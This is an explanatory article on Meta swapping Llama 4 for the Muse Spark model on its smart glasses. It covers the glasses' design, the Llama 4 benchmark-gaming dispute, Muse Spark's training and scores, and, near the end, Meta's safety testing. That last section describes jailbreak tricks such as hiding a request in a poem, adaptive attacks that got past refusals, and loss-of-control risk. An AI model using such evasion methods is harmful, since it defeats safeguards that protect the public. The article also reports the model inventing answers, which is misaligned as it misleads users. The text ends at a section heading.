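# Muse Spark replaces Llama 4 as the Meta AI model on Meta smart glasses

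## Meta AI, Llama 4 and Meta's smart glasses before the change

In spring 2026, Meta began replacing Llama 4, the artificial intelligence (AI) model behind the Meta AI assistant on its smart glasses, with a newer model, Muse Spark. The change came first to Ray-Ban Meta and Oakley Meta glasses, which have no screen, and only in the United States and Canada, according to Android Central's *Meta's Muse Spark arrives on AI Glasses Gen 1* (2026). Meta Ray-Ban Display, which has a small screen in one lens, continued to use a custom version of Llama 4, according to UploadVR's *Meta's Muse Spark AI Model Replacing Llama 4 On Its Smart Glasses*. Meta later updated that model of glasses too.

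### The assistant and the model behind it

Meta AI is a product that people use through WhatsApp, Instagram, Messenger, a separate app, the web or a pair of glasses. Meta decides what it sounds like and which features it has. The model is the component that turns a question into an answer, and Meta can replace it without renaming the product. After the change, glasses owners still said "Hey Meta" to the same assistant, but a different model produced the answers. Press reports sometimes confuse the product with the model. UploadVR's article opens by describing Muse Spark as "replacing Meta AI", though the rest of the article makes clear that only the model changed.

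A model of this kind consists mostly of numbers called weights, or parameters, which training adjusts step by step until the model's predictions are good. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Some developers publish the weights under a licence, which makes the model open-weight. Meta had done this with its earlier models, which anyone could download for free, run on their own equipment and modify (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). A closed model stays on its maker's computers, and outsiders can use it only through the maker's apps or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model and receive answers. Llama 4 was open-weight, and Muse Spark was closed at launch.

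Models read and write in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one, and images are converted into tokens too. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) reports that the company trained Llama 4 on more than 30 trillion tokens. Training compute is the calculation used once to build a model. Inference compute is the calculation the finished model needs for each answer, and it matters more to people wearing smart glasses because they have to wait for it. It need not grow in step with the model's size. Llama 4 Maverick, the stronger of the two models that Meta released, has 400 billion parameters, but its "mixture of experts" design uses only 17 billion of them for each token. The other parameters still take up memory but add nothing to the calculation for that token, so answers are cheaper and quicker. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025),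 citing the testing firm Artificial Analysis, put Maverick's median price in April 2025 at 24 cents per million input tokens and 77 cents per million output tokens. OpenAI's GPT-4o cost up to ten times as much.

### The glasses on sale in early 2026

Meta makes its glasses with EssilorLuxottica, the eyewear group that owns Ray-Ban and Oakley, and says the partners have sold millions of pairs over five years. Ray-Ban Meta glasses came out in 2023 and were in their second generation by 2025. The Oakley Meta range had two models, the HSTN and the Vanguard. The Vanguard is designed for sports and can report a runner's pace from a paired Garmin device. All of these glasses have microphones, a 12-megapixel wide-angle camera and small speakers that sit near the ear without covering it, according to Meta's *Discover the world with multimodal AI glasses*. They have no screen, so they can give Meta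 AI's answers only as sound.

Meta Ray-Ban Display adds a full-colour screen of 600 by 600 pixels, visible to one eye, and a wristband with eight sensors, according to slides by Norman (2025). The sensors pick up electrical signals in the wrist, so the wearer can scroll, zoom or write a message with small hand movements, according to Built In's *Meta Glasses*. The screen can show captions and walking directions, and Meta AI can show pictures on it as well as speak.

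### The path of a question from the frame to Meta's servers

In Meta's example of a question with a photo, a museum visitor looks at a painting, says "Hey Meta, which artist painted this?" and hears that it is a Monet. The glasses send the request through the phone to Meta's servers before the visitor hears the answer.

@Scale's *Advancing AI Wearables* (2025) describes how Meta engineered the Ray-Ban Meta glasses. A low-power microcontroller in the frame only detects the wake word, "Hey Meta". A stronger chip beside it runs separate small models for turning speech into text, interpreting commands, reading printed text in images and turning text into speech. A wearer can skip the wake word by holding down the touchpad, if the settings allow it, according to Meta's *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025).

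Sending the photo to a server is the slow part, and at full size, about 3,000 by 4,000 pixels, it can take several seconds. A thumbnail of 450 by 600 pixels takes a few hundred milliseconds, but even a person can't read small print on it. *Lumos* (Shenoy, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024), a paper from engineers in Meta's hardware division, describes a system in which the device reads the text from the full-size photo while it sends the thumbnail. The model on the server then receives the thumbnail, the recognised words with their positions, and the wearer's question. On questions about text in a scene, the model answered 52% correctly with the thumbnail alone and 80% when it also had the recognised words. The time from taking the photo to the model's answer averaged five seconds or less. Lumos is a research system, and the glasses on sale may differ from it in detail, but @Scale reports the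 same approach for Ray-Ban Meta, where the glasses may start reading text or shrinking the image before the wearer has finished the request.

The data goes from the frame to the phone, where the Meta AI app connects to Meta's network and handles contacts, messages and links to services such as Spotify. Meta AI requires both the app and an internet connection, according to Meta's *How to use AI glasses*. Without them, the wearer can still take photos and videos, use some voice controls and listen to audio from the phone over Bluetooth.

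The servers hold the large model and connect it to web search and to a memory of the user's earlier requests. Llama 4 ran there. Meta's help page on visual questions confirms that the glasses "send a photo to Meta's cloud" and that the answer comes back as audio. The app keeps the request, the image and the reply for the user to look at later. The documents disagree about where the answer is converted into speech. Shenoy and colleagues placed this step on the server, while the @Scale article, a year later, places it on the frame. Meta may have moved the step in between, or may use both.

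The glasses recognize speech in the frame, but the audio can still leave them. Under its privacy notice, Meta stores voice recordings and transcripts by default for up to a year, and trained reviewers check some of them. Owners in the United States can no longer opt out of this storage, but owners in the European Union can, according to Engadget's *Are Ray-Ban Meta glasses a privacy risk?*.

Live translation instead runs on the glasses themselves, using language packs that the user downloads beforehand. One of its product managers says in Meta's *Speaking Our Languages* that fitting a useful model onto the glasses was "already a difficult exercise". Battery limits and heat make it difficult. The @Scale article describes how the glasses slow down parts of the chip so that the battery does not cut out, and refuse to record video when the frame gets too hot. The text-reading models in Lumos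 total about 8 megabytes, while even the smaller of the two released Llama 4 models needs an Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor.

An assistant that depends on a distant server works poorly where the signal is weak, but its maker can give old glasses a new model without changing the hardware. The move from Llama 4 to Muse Spark relies on this. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, gives such updates as one of two reasons why cloud computing has become indispensable to these devices. The other is that large models exceed what a wearable chip can run. Replacing Llama 4 would not by itself improve anything that happens in the frame, so if the microphones record a question unclearly or the camera blurs a sign, the new model starts from the same bad input.

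### Llama 4 and the dispute over its scores

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025. Two models were available to download: Scout, with 109 billion parameters, and Maverick, with 400 billion. A third, Behemoth, with nearly two trillion, was still in training, and Meta used its outputs to help train Maverick. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a later technical summary, lists Behemoth only as a preview. On the release date, Meta also put Llama 4 into its assistant in WhatsApp, Messenger, Instagram and on the web. The announcement did not mention the glasses, which began running on Llama 4 later.

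Meta's headline claims for Maverick included a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The score put Maverick second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reported that researchers noticed in the small print that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version", which Meta had tuned for conversation and had not released. LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was a customised model, and tightened its policies. It also published more than 2,000 of the paired answers. The experimental version's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, and when LMArena corrected for style, the model dropped from second place to fifth. The Decoder reported that the downloadable version of Maverick ranked 32nd.

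Meta had disclosed the substitution, though only in fine print, and The Verge noted that it broke no explicit rule of the site. A Meta spokesperson said that the company experiments "with all types of custom variants". *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of the site's data, counted 27 private Meta models on the main leaderboard in the month before the release, against 10 from Google, the next most active company. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said in remarks quoted by Willison (2025) that it had been "relatively easy" to tune a Maverick for the top of the table, and that such rankings are a poor guide to what users value. He may well be right, although Meta had included the ranking in its own list of takeaways.

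Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times on leaving that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun was by then starting a rival venture, which is a reason for some caution about his tone. The substance is hard to dispute, though, because Kahn reports that Meta itself later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its scores.

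*Life After Llama* reports that critics separately accused Meta of training Llama 4 on the answers to the tests. This practice, called contamination, would make the scores meaningless. Ahmad Al-Dahle, then Meta's head of generative AI, replied that "that's simply not true and we would never do that", and attributed the uneven quality users saw to services that had not yet set the models up properly. The LMArena affair leaves the allegation unresolved, because that site has no answer key to leak, and tuning a model to please voters is different from training it on test questions.

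The models that Meta did release had mixed results in independent tests. Maverick first scored 49 on Artificial Analysis's index, which combines several benchmarks. This put it ahead of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one point behind GPT-4o and four behind the Chinese model DeepSeek V3, which used about twice as many active parameters. The Llama models did much worse on long texts. In Fiction.live's test of whether a model can follow a complicated story, Maverick scored 28.1% and Scout 15.6% at 120,000 tokens, compared with 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta had advertised Scout as able to handle 10 million tokens.

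So the released Maverick was a respectable model with a serious weakness, and it fell well short of the near-leader Meta had announced. Its rivals then kept improving, while Meta had no successor for a year. The research group Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into one scale. Its page *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the model 15th of 101 at its release and 160th of the 248 models the group now tracks.

### The founding of Meta Superintelligence Labs

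LeCun said Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" in Llama 4 and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a non-voting 49% stake in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers. As part of the deal, Scale's co-founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, became Meta's first chief AI officer and took charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL). Kahn writes that Wang and Zuckerberg then recruited from rival laboratories, with pay packages that reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars, including shares. Meta also committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing infrastructure.

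UploadVR says, without giving a number, that Zuckerberg laid off much of the old team, while LeCun says people were pushed aside and many left. According to Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta's Maverick model*, Meta at one point paused AI hiring to restructure the new division, amid friction between newcomers and existing staff and investors' worries about cost. Smith's *The rise of Yann LeCun* (2025) reports that LeCun's plan to leave became public in November 2025. In March 2026 Meta set up a second AI group under Maher Saba, a vice president who had worked in the company's virtual and augmented reality unit. Saba reports to the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, rather than to Wang. Many observers saw the move as a hedge in case MSL's longer-term research was slow to help Meta's products.

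MSL spent nine months rebuilding Meta's methods for training models, and on 8 April 2026 it announced the first result, Muse Spark. The model launched first in Meta's own apps and was due to reach the glasses within weeks.

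## How Muse Spark was built and how it scored

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), a technical post published on launch day, calls the model the first product of a "ground-up overhaul" of the company's AI work. Muse Spark takes in text, images and speech but produces only text, according to *Life After Llama*. It is a reasoning model, so it can write out intermediate steps, or "think", before it answers. The two Llama 4 models that Meta released answered without such steps.

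The post covers pretraining, reinforcement learning and the thinking the finished model does on each question. It outlines Meta's methods and contains few figures. Meta did not disclose the model's size, architecture or training data in April, though it later gave parameter counts for version 1.2.

### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

In pretraining, a model learns to predict what comes next in a vast collection of text and images. Muse Spark acquired its general knowledge and ability to interpret pictures at this stage. During its nine-month rebuild, Meta changed the architecture, the procedure that adjusts the weights, and the selection of training data. Meta says these changes together produce more capability per unit of calculation, but it does not say how much each one contributed. Meta plans to validate each generation of Muse models before building a larger one, according to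 Channel Post MEA's *Meta Launches Muse Spark to Supercharge Meta AI Performance*. Muse Spark was the first step on what Meta calls its "scaling ladder", and larger models were in development in April.

Reinforcement learning follows pretraining. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make successful approaches more likely. This training often becomes unstable at large scale. Meta says its new system avoids the problem and improves the model smoothly, and cites two measures, pass@1 and pass@16, as evidence.

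Pass@1 is the chance that the model solves a task in one attempt. Testers often estimate it by running the same task several times and averaging the results, as Artificial Analysis does in its own benchmarks. Pass@16 is the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@16 is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶, so a model with a pass@1 of 10% has a pass@16 of about 81%.

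Meta reports both pass@1 and pass@16 because reinforcement learning can make a model more reliable and narrower at the same time. A model that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the other half has a pass@1 of 50%, as does a model with an even chance on every task. The first model's pass@16 is also 50%, because its extra attempts never help, while the second's is above 99.99%. Training that only reinforced solutions the model could already find would raise pass@1 but barely raise pass@16. For Muse Spark, Meta reports "log-linear" growth in both, so each doubling of the training steps added roughly the same number of points. It concludes that the model became more reliable without losing variety in its reasoning.

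These two curves cover the tasks Meta used for training, where one would expect at least some improvement. Meta also shows accuracy rising on tasks the model had not seen, which is better evidence. But Meta chose those tasks too, and new tasks that resemble the training tasks are easier than tasks of an unfamiliar kind.

### The penalty on thinking time

Thinking tends to improve answers, but every extra token costs money and makes the user wait. Meta therefore trained Muse Spark to get as many answers right as possible while paying a penalty for long thinking. It has not published the formula. In its simplest form, such a rule would be:

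reward = correctness − λ × number of thinking tokens

Here λ is the penalty for each token. Suppose it is 0.01 points per thousand tokens. A solution that takes 20,000 tokens and is right 80% of the time scores 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 on average. One that takes 8,000 tokens and is right 78% of the time scores 0.78 − 0.08 = 0.70, so training would favour the shorter one.

Meta saw an unusual pattern on some tests, including AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The model first improved by thinking for longer. The penalty then led it to solve the same kind of problem with far fewer tokens, which Meta calls "thought compression". After that, it lengthened its solutions again and became even more accurate. The simple formula makes the first two steps easy to understand. Longer thinking raises the reward while it turns many wrong answers into right ones, but once the model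 solves most problems, it can raise the reward more easily by shortening its solutions. Meta doesn't explain the later lengthening. Perhaps, once the model could do more with each token, the gain from extra thinking again outweighed the penalty.

Independent figures support the claim that Muse Spark is efficient, at least for the April model. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the model used 58 million tokens to complete the firm's Intelligence Index, compared with 120 million for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 157 million for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, used 57 million and scored higher. Later versions of Muse Spark were less efficient. According to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3*, version 1.3 at its highest setting used 123 million tokens on a later edition of the index, nearly twice the median for comparable models. The two totals come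 from different tests, but Muse Spark had gone from using among the fewest tokens in its class to using among the most.

### Parallel agents and the three modes

A model can also do more thinking on a question without making the user wait much longer. Several copies of it, called agents, work on the question at the same time, propose solutions, refine them and combine the results. At 100 tokens a second, a single agent would take more than 13 minutes to write 80,000 tokens of thinking. Eight agents writing 10,000 tokens each would do about the same amount of calculation in 100 seconds, plus the time to combine their work.

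Meta reports that parallel agents did better than a single agent with a comparable delay. The comparison is fair from the user's side, but it leaves out the cost. If eight agents each run for as long as one would alone, the user waits about as long, but Meta pays for roughly eight times as much computation.

Muse Spark has three modes. Instant is for quick replies, Thinking works through a single chain of reasoning, and Contemplating uses parallel agents. At launch, Meta was still rolling out Contemplating on the meta.ai website.

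The choice of mode matters a great deal on glasses because a voice assistant has to answer most questions with little or no thinking. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gives no speed for the April model, because it had no public API, but the firm timed later versions. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) puts the wait before the first word of an answer at about 21 seconds, and version 1.3 took about 10 or 30 seconds, depending on the setting. Those settings are for difficult work, and 20 seconds is too long to wait to hear who made a painting. The best-known scores for Muse Spark come from its slower modes, so they probably overstate the quality of a quick spoken answer.

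### What "an order of magnitude less compute" means

Meta says its new pretraining method can match Llama 4 Maverick's capabilities with "over an order of magnitude less compute", or less than a tenth as much. That figure is for training compute, while the speed of an answer depends on inference compute. Press accounts of the change on the glasses nevertheless used the figure to explain why Muse Spark answers quickly.

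To make the comparison, Meta trained a series of small models with the new method and fitted a scaling law to the results, which is a curve that relates a model's performance to the amount of computation used to train it. Meta then used the curve to estimate how much computation the new method would need to train a hypothetical model as good as Maverick, and compared that with what Maverick had needed. Muse Spark itself is a much better model, and Meta has not said how much computation was used to train it. The total may well have been larger than Maverick's.

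Two rules of thumb show why the saving says little about speed. Running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about six, because the model also has to work out how to adjust each weight. So:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

inference compute per token ≈ 2 × active parameters

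Maverick has 17 billion active parameters and was trained on about 22 trillion tokens, according to Meta's model card. (Meta's figure of more than 30 trillion tokens for Llama 4 is the size of the whole pool of training data.) Training Maverick therefore took about 6 × 17 billion × 22 trillion = 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, and generating each token of an answer takes 2 × 17 billion = 34 billion operations.

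A tenth of the training compute is 2.2 × 10²³ operations. A developer could use that amount to train models of very different sizes, as the table shows. The last three rows are hypothetical models, and the example assumes that the new method makes each as good as Maverick.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training operations | Operations per answer token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17 billion | 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 34 billion |
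| Same size, a tenth of the data | 17 billion | 2.2 trillion | 2.2 × 10²³ | 34 billion |
| A tenth of the size, same data | 1.7 billion | 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10²³ | 3.4 billion |
| Twice the size, a twentieth of the data | 34 billion | 1.1 trillion | 2.2 × 10²³ | 68 billion |

All three hypothetical models meet Meta's claim, but one costs as much to run as Maverick, one costs a tenth as much and one costs twice as much. Without Muse Spark's parameter count, nobody outside Meta could tell in April which one it resembled.

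A smaller model can lose its compute advantage by thinking before it answers. Maverick needs 200 × 34 billion = 6.8 trillion operations for a 200-token answer. If the smallest model in the table thinks for 1,800 tokens before writing a 200-token answer, it needs 2,000 × 3.4 billion operations, which is also 6.8 trillion. If Muse Spark does answer faster on the glasses, Instant mode and the penalty on long thinking are more likely reasons than the compute saved in pretraining. The model's size and Meta's servers may also help. Sending the photo takes just as long with either model.

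Meta's claim about training is plausible but hard to check. It depends on whether the curve Meta fitted to small models holds for larger ones, and it covers pretraining but not reinforcement learning. Maverick is also a weak comparison for a 2026 model, and matching it with little compute does not show how much compute Muse Spark needed to go so far beyond it.

### Scores in spring 2026

The most widely quoted result came from Artificial Analysis, which Meta gave early access to the model. Version 4.0 of its Intelligence Index combined ten tests of agents, coding, scientific reasoning and general knowledge, according to VentureBeat. With reasoning switched on, Muse Spark scored 52 and ranked fourth, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, both on 57, and Claude Opus 4.6 on 53.

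Llama 4 Maverick scored 18 on the same index. Its score of 49 in April 2025 came from an older, easier set of tests. Part of the jump from 18 to 52 comes from Muse Spark's use of thinking, which Maverick lacked, but it is still a very large improvement for a single release. Artificial Analysis wrote that Meta had "essentially" closed the gap to the leading models.

Muse Spark soon fell behind again. lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜*, a copy of the ranking from 31 May, lists the newly released Claude Opus 4.8 at 61, GPT-5.5 at 60 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still at 57. At least seven models from five companies then scored higher than Muse Spark, which had 52. One of them was Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 54. Muse Spark was no longer among the top few models while Meta was still bringing it to glasses owners.

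The individual test results are more useful. Those in this table come from Artificial Analysis and *Life After Llama*, and the last column shows who ran each test.

| Test | Muse Spark | Rivals at launch | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (questions with images) | 80.5% | Gemini 3.1 Pro 82.4% | Artificial Analysis |
| CharXiv Reasoning (charts and figures) | 86.4% | GPT-5.4 82.8%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 80.2% | Meta |
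| Humanity's Last Exam, Thinking mode | 39.9% | Gemini 3.1 Pro 44.7%, GPT-5.4 41.6% | Artificial Analysis |
| HealthBench Hard (health advice) | 42.8% | GPT-5.4 40.1% | Meta |
| DeepSearchQA (research on the web) | 74.8% | Claude Opus 4.6 73.7% | Meta |
| Coding Index | 47 | GPT-5.4 57, Gemini 3.1 Pro 56, Claude Sonnet 4.6 51 | Artificial Analysis |
| GDPval-AA (office work, rating) | 1427 | GPT-5.4 1676, Claude Sonnet 4.6 1648, Gemini 3.1 Pro 1320 | Artificial Analysis |

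Every first place in the table comes from Meta's own testing. The results may still be right, and Artificial Analysis also found Muse Spark strong on images. But the independent results deserve more weight after the dispute over Llama 4's scores.

The image results are the most relevant ones for glasses with a camera. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored higher than Muse Spark on MMMU-Pro, which has 1,730 multiple-choice questions with ten options each. Its pictures are study material, though, while a wearer's photo may be crooked or badly lit. Meta's demonstrations also relied heavily on a screen. In one, Muse Spark marks the parts of a coffee machine in a photo, and in another it puts green and red dots on food according to the user's diet. On glasses without a screen, it would have to describe this in words.

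Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very difficult questions from many academic fields. Meta reported that Muse Spark scored 58% on it in Contemplating mode, 18 points more than Artificial Analysis measured in Thinking mode. The 58% comes from several agents working together, unlike the rivals' scores in the table, so it does not put Muse Spark ahead of them. Meta compared Contemplating mode with Gemini Deep Think and GPT Pro, which also use much more computation on each question.

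Muse Spark has a published score of 89.5% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Scores this high make it hard to tell strong models apart. The test still counted for 6% of the index in June, but version 4.3.2 no longer included it.

Meta made health a priority, and more than 1,000 physicians helped it prepare training data for health questions. This may explain why Muse Spark scored highest of the models Meta compared on HealthBench Hard, a difficult subset of an OpenAI benchmark. In this kind of test, another AI model usually grades free-text replies against a list of criteria. Muse Spark still scored only 42.8%, so its lead over GPT-5.4 is no reason to rely on the assistant for medical advice.

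Meta admitted "current performance gaps" in coding and in long agentic tasks, which a model carries out step by step with little help. Independent tests showed the same weaknesses. Muse Spark was ten points behind GPT-5.4 on the Coding Index and well behind it on GDPval-AA, which rates models by comparing their work on realistic office tasks. It also trailed the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on a test of work in a computer terminal. These gaps matter little when someone asks their glasses to translate a menu, but they matter more if the assistant also has to book the table.

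The April version of Muse Spark also tended to give a false answer when it did not know the right one, a weakness that affects ordinary questions and that Meta's post does not mention. In July Artificial Analysis published the model's results on AA-Omniscience, which tests factual knowledge and measures how often a model makes things up. Muse Spark attempted 95% of the questions and got 45% right. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it failed to answer correctly, was 73%. A user can check a doubtful answer in seconds on a phone or computer, but may not think to check one heard through glasses. Version 1.1 lowered the hallucination rate to 38%, mainly by declining to answer more often.

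### The Muse series since April

Meta released three more versions of Muse Spark by early September, then a larger model, Muse Wonder, in October and a smaller one in November. Artificial Analysis changed its index several times over the same months, so the models' scores are easy to misread. Muse Wonder's score of 44 is lower than the 52 Muse Spark received in April, but that doesn't show that Muse Wonder is the weaker model.

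The first big change came in June, when Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced three tests in its index with harder ones and gave more weight to agentic tasks, where Meta had admitted a weakness. The April version of Muse Spark fell nine points, from 52 to 43, though the model itself had not changed. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 lost five points each, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost eleven.

In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) updated one test and replaced the models that grade three others. These changes moved most scores by less than a point but raised Muse Spark 1.2's by 2.7 points. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) described a new test on long professional documents, in which an answer earns credit only if it meets every criterion.

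The October revision, version 5, was larger. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed three tests, added two and upgraded three others. Tests with private questions or answers, which developers cannot easily train on, now make up 60 per cent of the index. The table shows how the same models scored on successive versions.

| Index version | Muse Spark (April) | Later Muse models | Highest-scoring rival |
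|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, spring | 52 | – | Claude Opus 4.8, 61 |
| 4.1, from June | 43 | Muse Spark 1.1: 51; 1.2: 54 | Claude Opus 5, 61 |
| 4.1.1, from August | – | Muse Spark 1.1: 53; 1.2: 57; 1.3: 62 | Claude Fable 5.1, 66 |
| 4.3.2 | 31 (estimate) | – | – |
| 5, from late October | – | Muse Spark 1.3: 37; Muse Wonder: 44; Muse Ember: 36 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 |

Only scores in the same row are comparable. Muse Wonder's 44 can be compared with Muse Spark 1.3's 37, which puts Meta's newer model seven points ahead. The April model has no published score on version 5, but its score had already fallen to an estimated 31 on version 4.3.2, and every later release of Muse Spark scored higher than it did.

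Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), from 2 September, focuses on the weaknesses of the April model. Meta trained version 1.3 on longer tasks and taught it to ask about unclear requests, check with the user before important actions and recognise its limits. According to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), the generally available setting scored 94% on GPQA Diamond and 47% on Humanity's Last Exam, and could take in a million tokens at once, compared with 262,000 for the April model. The highest setting, at first a preview for partners, scored 62 on the index, behind only models from Anthropic.

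Muse Spark 1.3 had been four points behind the leader, Claude Fable 5.1, but eight weeks later, on version 5 of the index, it was 21 points behind Claude Opus 5.5. Rivals had released new models in the meantime, which accounts for some of the difference. The new tests may account for the rest, since a model can do better on familiar public tests than on private ones. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 had a similar fall, from 60 to 32. The scores alone don't show how much each cause contributed.

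Meta's own research suggests that the kind of test did matter. *Muse Wonder*, which Meta published on 12 October 2026, discusses "benchmaxxing", a slang term for training a model to do well on popular benchmarks. Meta compared Muse Spark 1.3 with Muse Wonder Full, the stronger of two new models, on the kinds of task it had focused on in training and on kinds it had not. At the same level of performance on the familiar tasks, Muse Wonder Full did better on the unfamiliar ones. Meta says this is because the Muse Wonder models start from larger and stronger pretrained models, so what they learn later carries over more easily to new tasks. By this measure, Muse Spark 1.3's scores overstated how well it would handle unfamiliar work.

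Meta made Muse Wonder available through its API and its coding agent, Muse Code. Only Muse Code subscribers got Muse Wonder Full. Meta said it would soon add Muse Wonder to the Muse agent, starting with subscribers, and use it to develop specialised models for everyone else. Muse Wonder scored 44 on the index, behind Claude Opus 5.5 (58) and Kimi K3.1 Pro (46). Running it on the index cost $6.95 per task, compared with $2.39 for Muse Spark 1.3.

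Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) announced Muse Ember on 9 November, for routine work that agents repeat all day, such as extracting information from documents. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) put its score at 36 and its cost at 14 cents per task. That score is within a point of Muse Spark 1.3's, for about a seventeenth of the cost. On 8 December Meta replaced it with Muse Ember 1.1, which scores 41 at 8 cents per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember 1.1 scores 41 on the Intelligence Index* (2026).

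Muse Ember's low price would suit an assistant with a very large user base, but factual knowledge is its weak point. The first version answered 21% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly and declined to answer 64%. Version 1.1 answered 25% correctly, but its hallucination rate rose from 17% to 24%, still far below the April Muse Spark's 73%.

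## What safety testing of Muse Spark found

Before the launch, Meta tested whether Muse Spark could help someone cause a catastrophe, and how it behaved when people tried to misuse it. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* sets the rules for this testing, and its current version dates from 7 April 2026, the day before the launch. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, gives the results. Meta concluded that the model needed safeguards against helping with chemical and biological weapons, that its safeguards worked, and that the remaining risk was low enough to release the model in Meta AI.

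### How Meta decides whether to release a model

The Framework covers three risk areas. The chemical and biological area covers help with making or improving weapons. Cybersecurity covers large-scale break-ins, automated discovery and use of unknown flaws in popular software, and mass fraud. Loss of control means people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system, and have no feasible way to regain that ability. Meta concentrates on testing a model before release and monitoring it afterwards, two protections that would probably have to fail first, rather than trying to list every way loss of control could end.

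For each area, Meta writes "threat scenarios", which are specific ways a catastrophe could happen. In one, a small group with little skill carries out a complex biological procedure because an AI model guides them. Meta then assigns the model one of three risk levels.

| Level | When a model reaches it | What Meta requires |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | It could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario | Nothing specific to these risks |
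| High | Deploying it could substantially contribute to a threat scenario | Safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate before deployment |
| Critical | Developing it further could do so, or deploying it could uniquely enable a scenario and no safeguard would prevent that | The same reduction before deployment, and acceptable risk before further development |

The level describes the model before safeguards, so Meta tests twice. It first tests for dangerous abilities on the model without the product's filters, and sometimes on a "helpful-only" version that has had no safety training. It then tests Meta AI as users get it, with its filters and hidden instructions, to see how much risk remains.

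The previous version of the Framework, from February 2025, set "Do not release" as the measure for a high-risk model, which the new version changes to "Deploy with mitigations". Meta also lowered the threshold for high risk, so that a model now has to "substantially contribute" to a scenario rather than "uniquely enable" one. More models should therefore count as high-risk, but because that label no longer rules out release, the checks on the safeguards matter more. The director of alignment and risk makes the final decision with the chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, whose division built Muse Spark.

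### Help with chemical and biological weapons

Muse Spark reached the high level in this area. It scored 49.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments with viruses. That was well above the expert baseline, and Llama 4 Maverick scored 26.1%. Such knowledge has many legitimate uses, so Meta also worked with the company Faculty on 44 tasks that would normally hold an attacker back. Fifteen concerned chemical weapons, 16 concerned biological weapons, and 13 covered practical matters such as planning an attack and keeping it secret.

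Experts wrote a marking scheme for each task, and another AI model marked the answers. Meta called an answer "possibly enabling" if it earned at least half of the points on average, and "likely enabling" if it earned at least 70%. The helpful-only Muse Spark reached one of these levels on 10 of the 15 chemical tasks, 8 of the 16 biological tasks and 12 of the 13 practical ones. An open-weight model that Meta does not name did about as well, reaching them on 8, 9 and 12 tasks respectively. An attacker could therefore already download a similar model, although that does not make it safe to offer the same help to Meta AI's users.

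The scores could understate or overstate the risk. Meta considers them a lower bound because the models had no internet access or other tools. But the experts disagreed about what an attacker would need, and earning 50% of the points on a marking scheme is some way from producing a working weapon. Meta concluded only that it could not rule out a substantial contribution from the model, which was enough to require safeguards under the Framework.

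Meta removed some material from the training data, trained Muse Spark to refuse dangerous requests, and added filters to the product. Meta also looks for suspicious patterns in a user's behaviour over time. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) explains that Meta taught the model its safety rules and the reasons for them, so that it could handle situations nobody had foreseen.

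Meta then measured how often Meta AI refused dangerous biology requests. It refused 98.0% of the 501 requests in the BioTIER set, compared with 95.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and about 75% for GPT-5.4. On 63 virology questions that biosecurity specialists think a model should decline, Meta AI refused 86.7%, Claude 47.6% and GPT-5.4 8.6%. Meta also tried five standard tricks for getting around refusals on the BioTIER requests, such as hiding the request in a poem. Meta AI still refused at least 92.6% of the requests with each trick.

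These results easily beat the Framework's example pass marks, which are 80% for plain requests and 40% under attack. But the attacks used fixed templates, and a determined person would change tactics after each refusal. Meta says it will look into testing its chemical and biological safeguards against attacks that adapt. When Meta tried adaptive attacks with other harmful requests, they worked on Muse Spark in cases where fixed ones had failed.

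### Cyberattacks and loss of control

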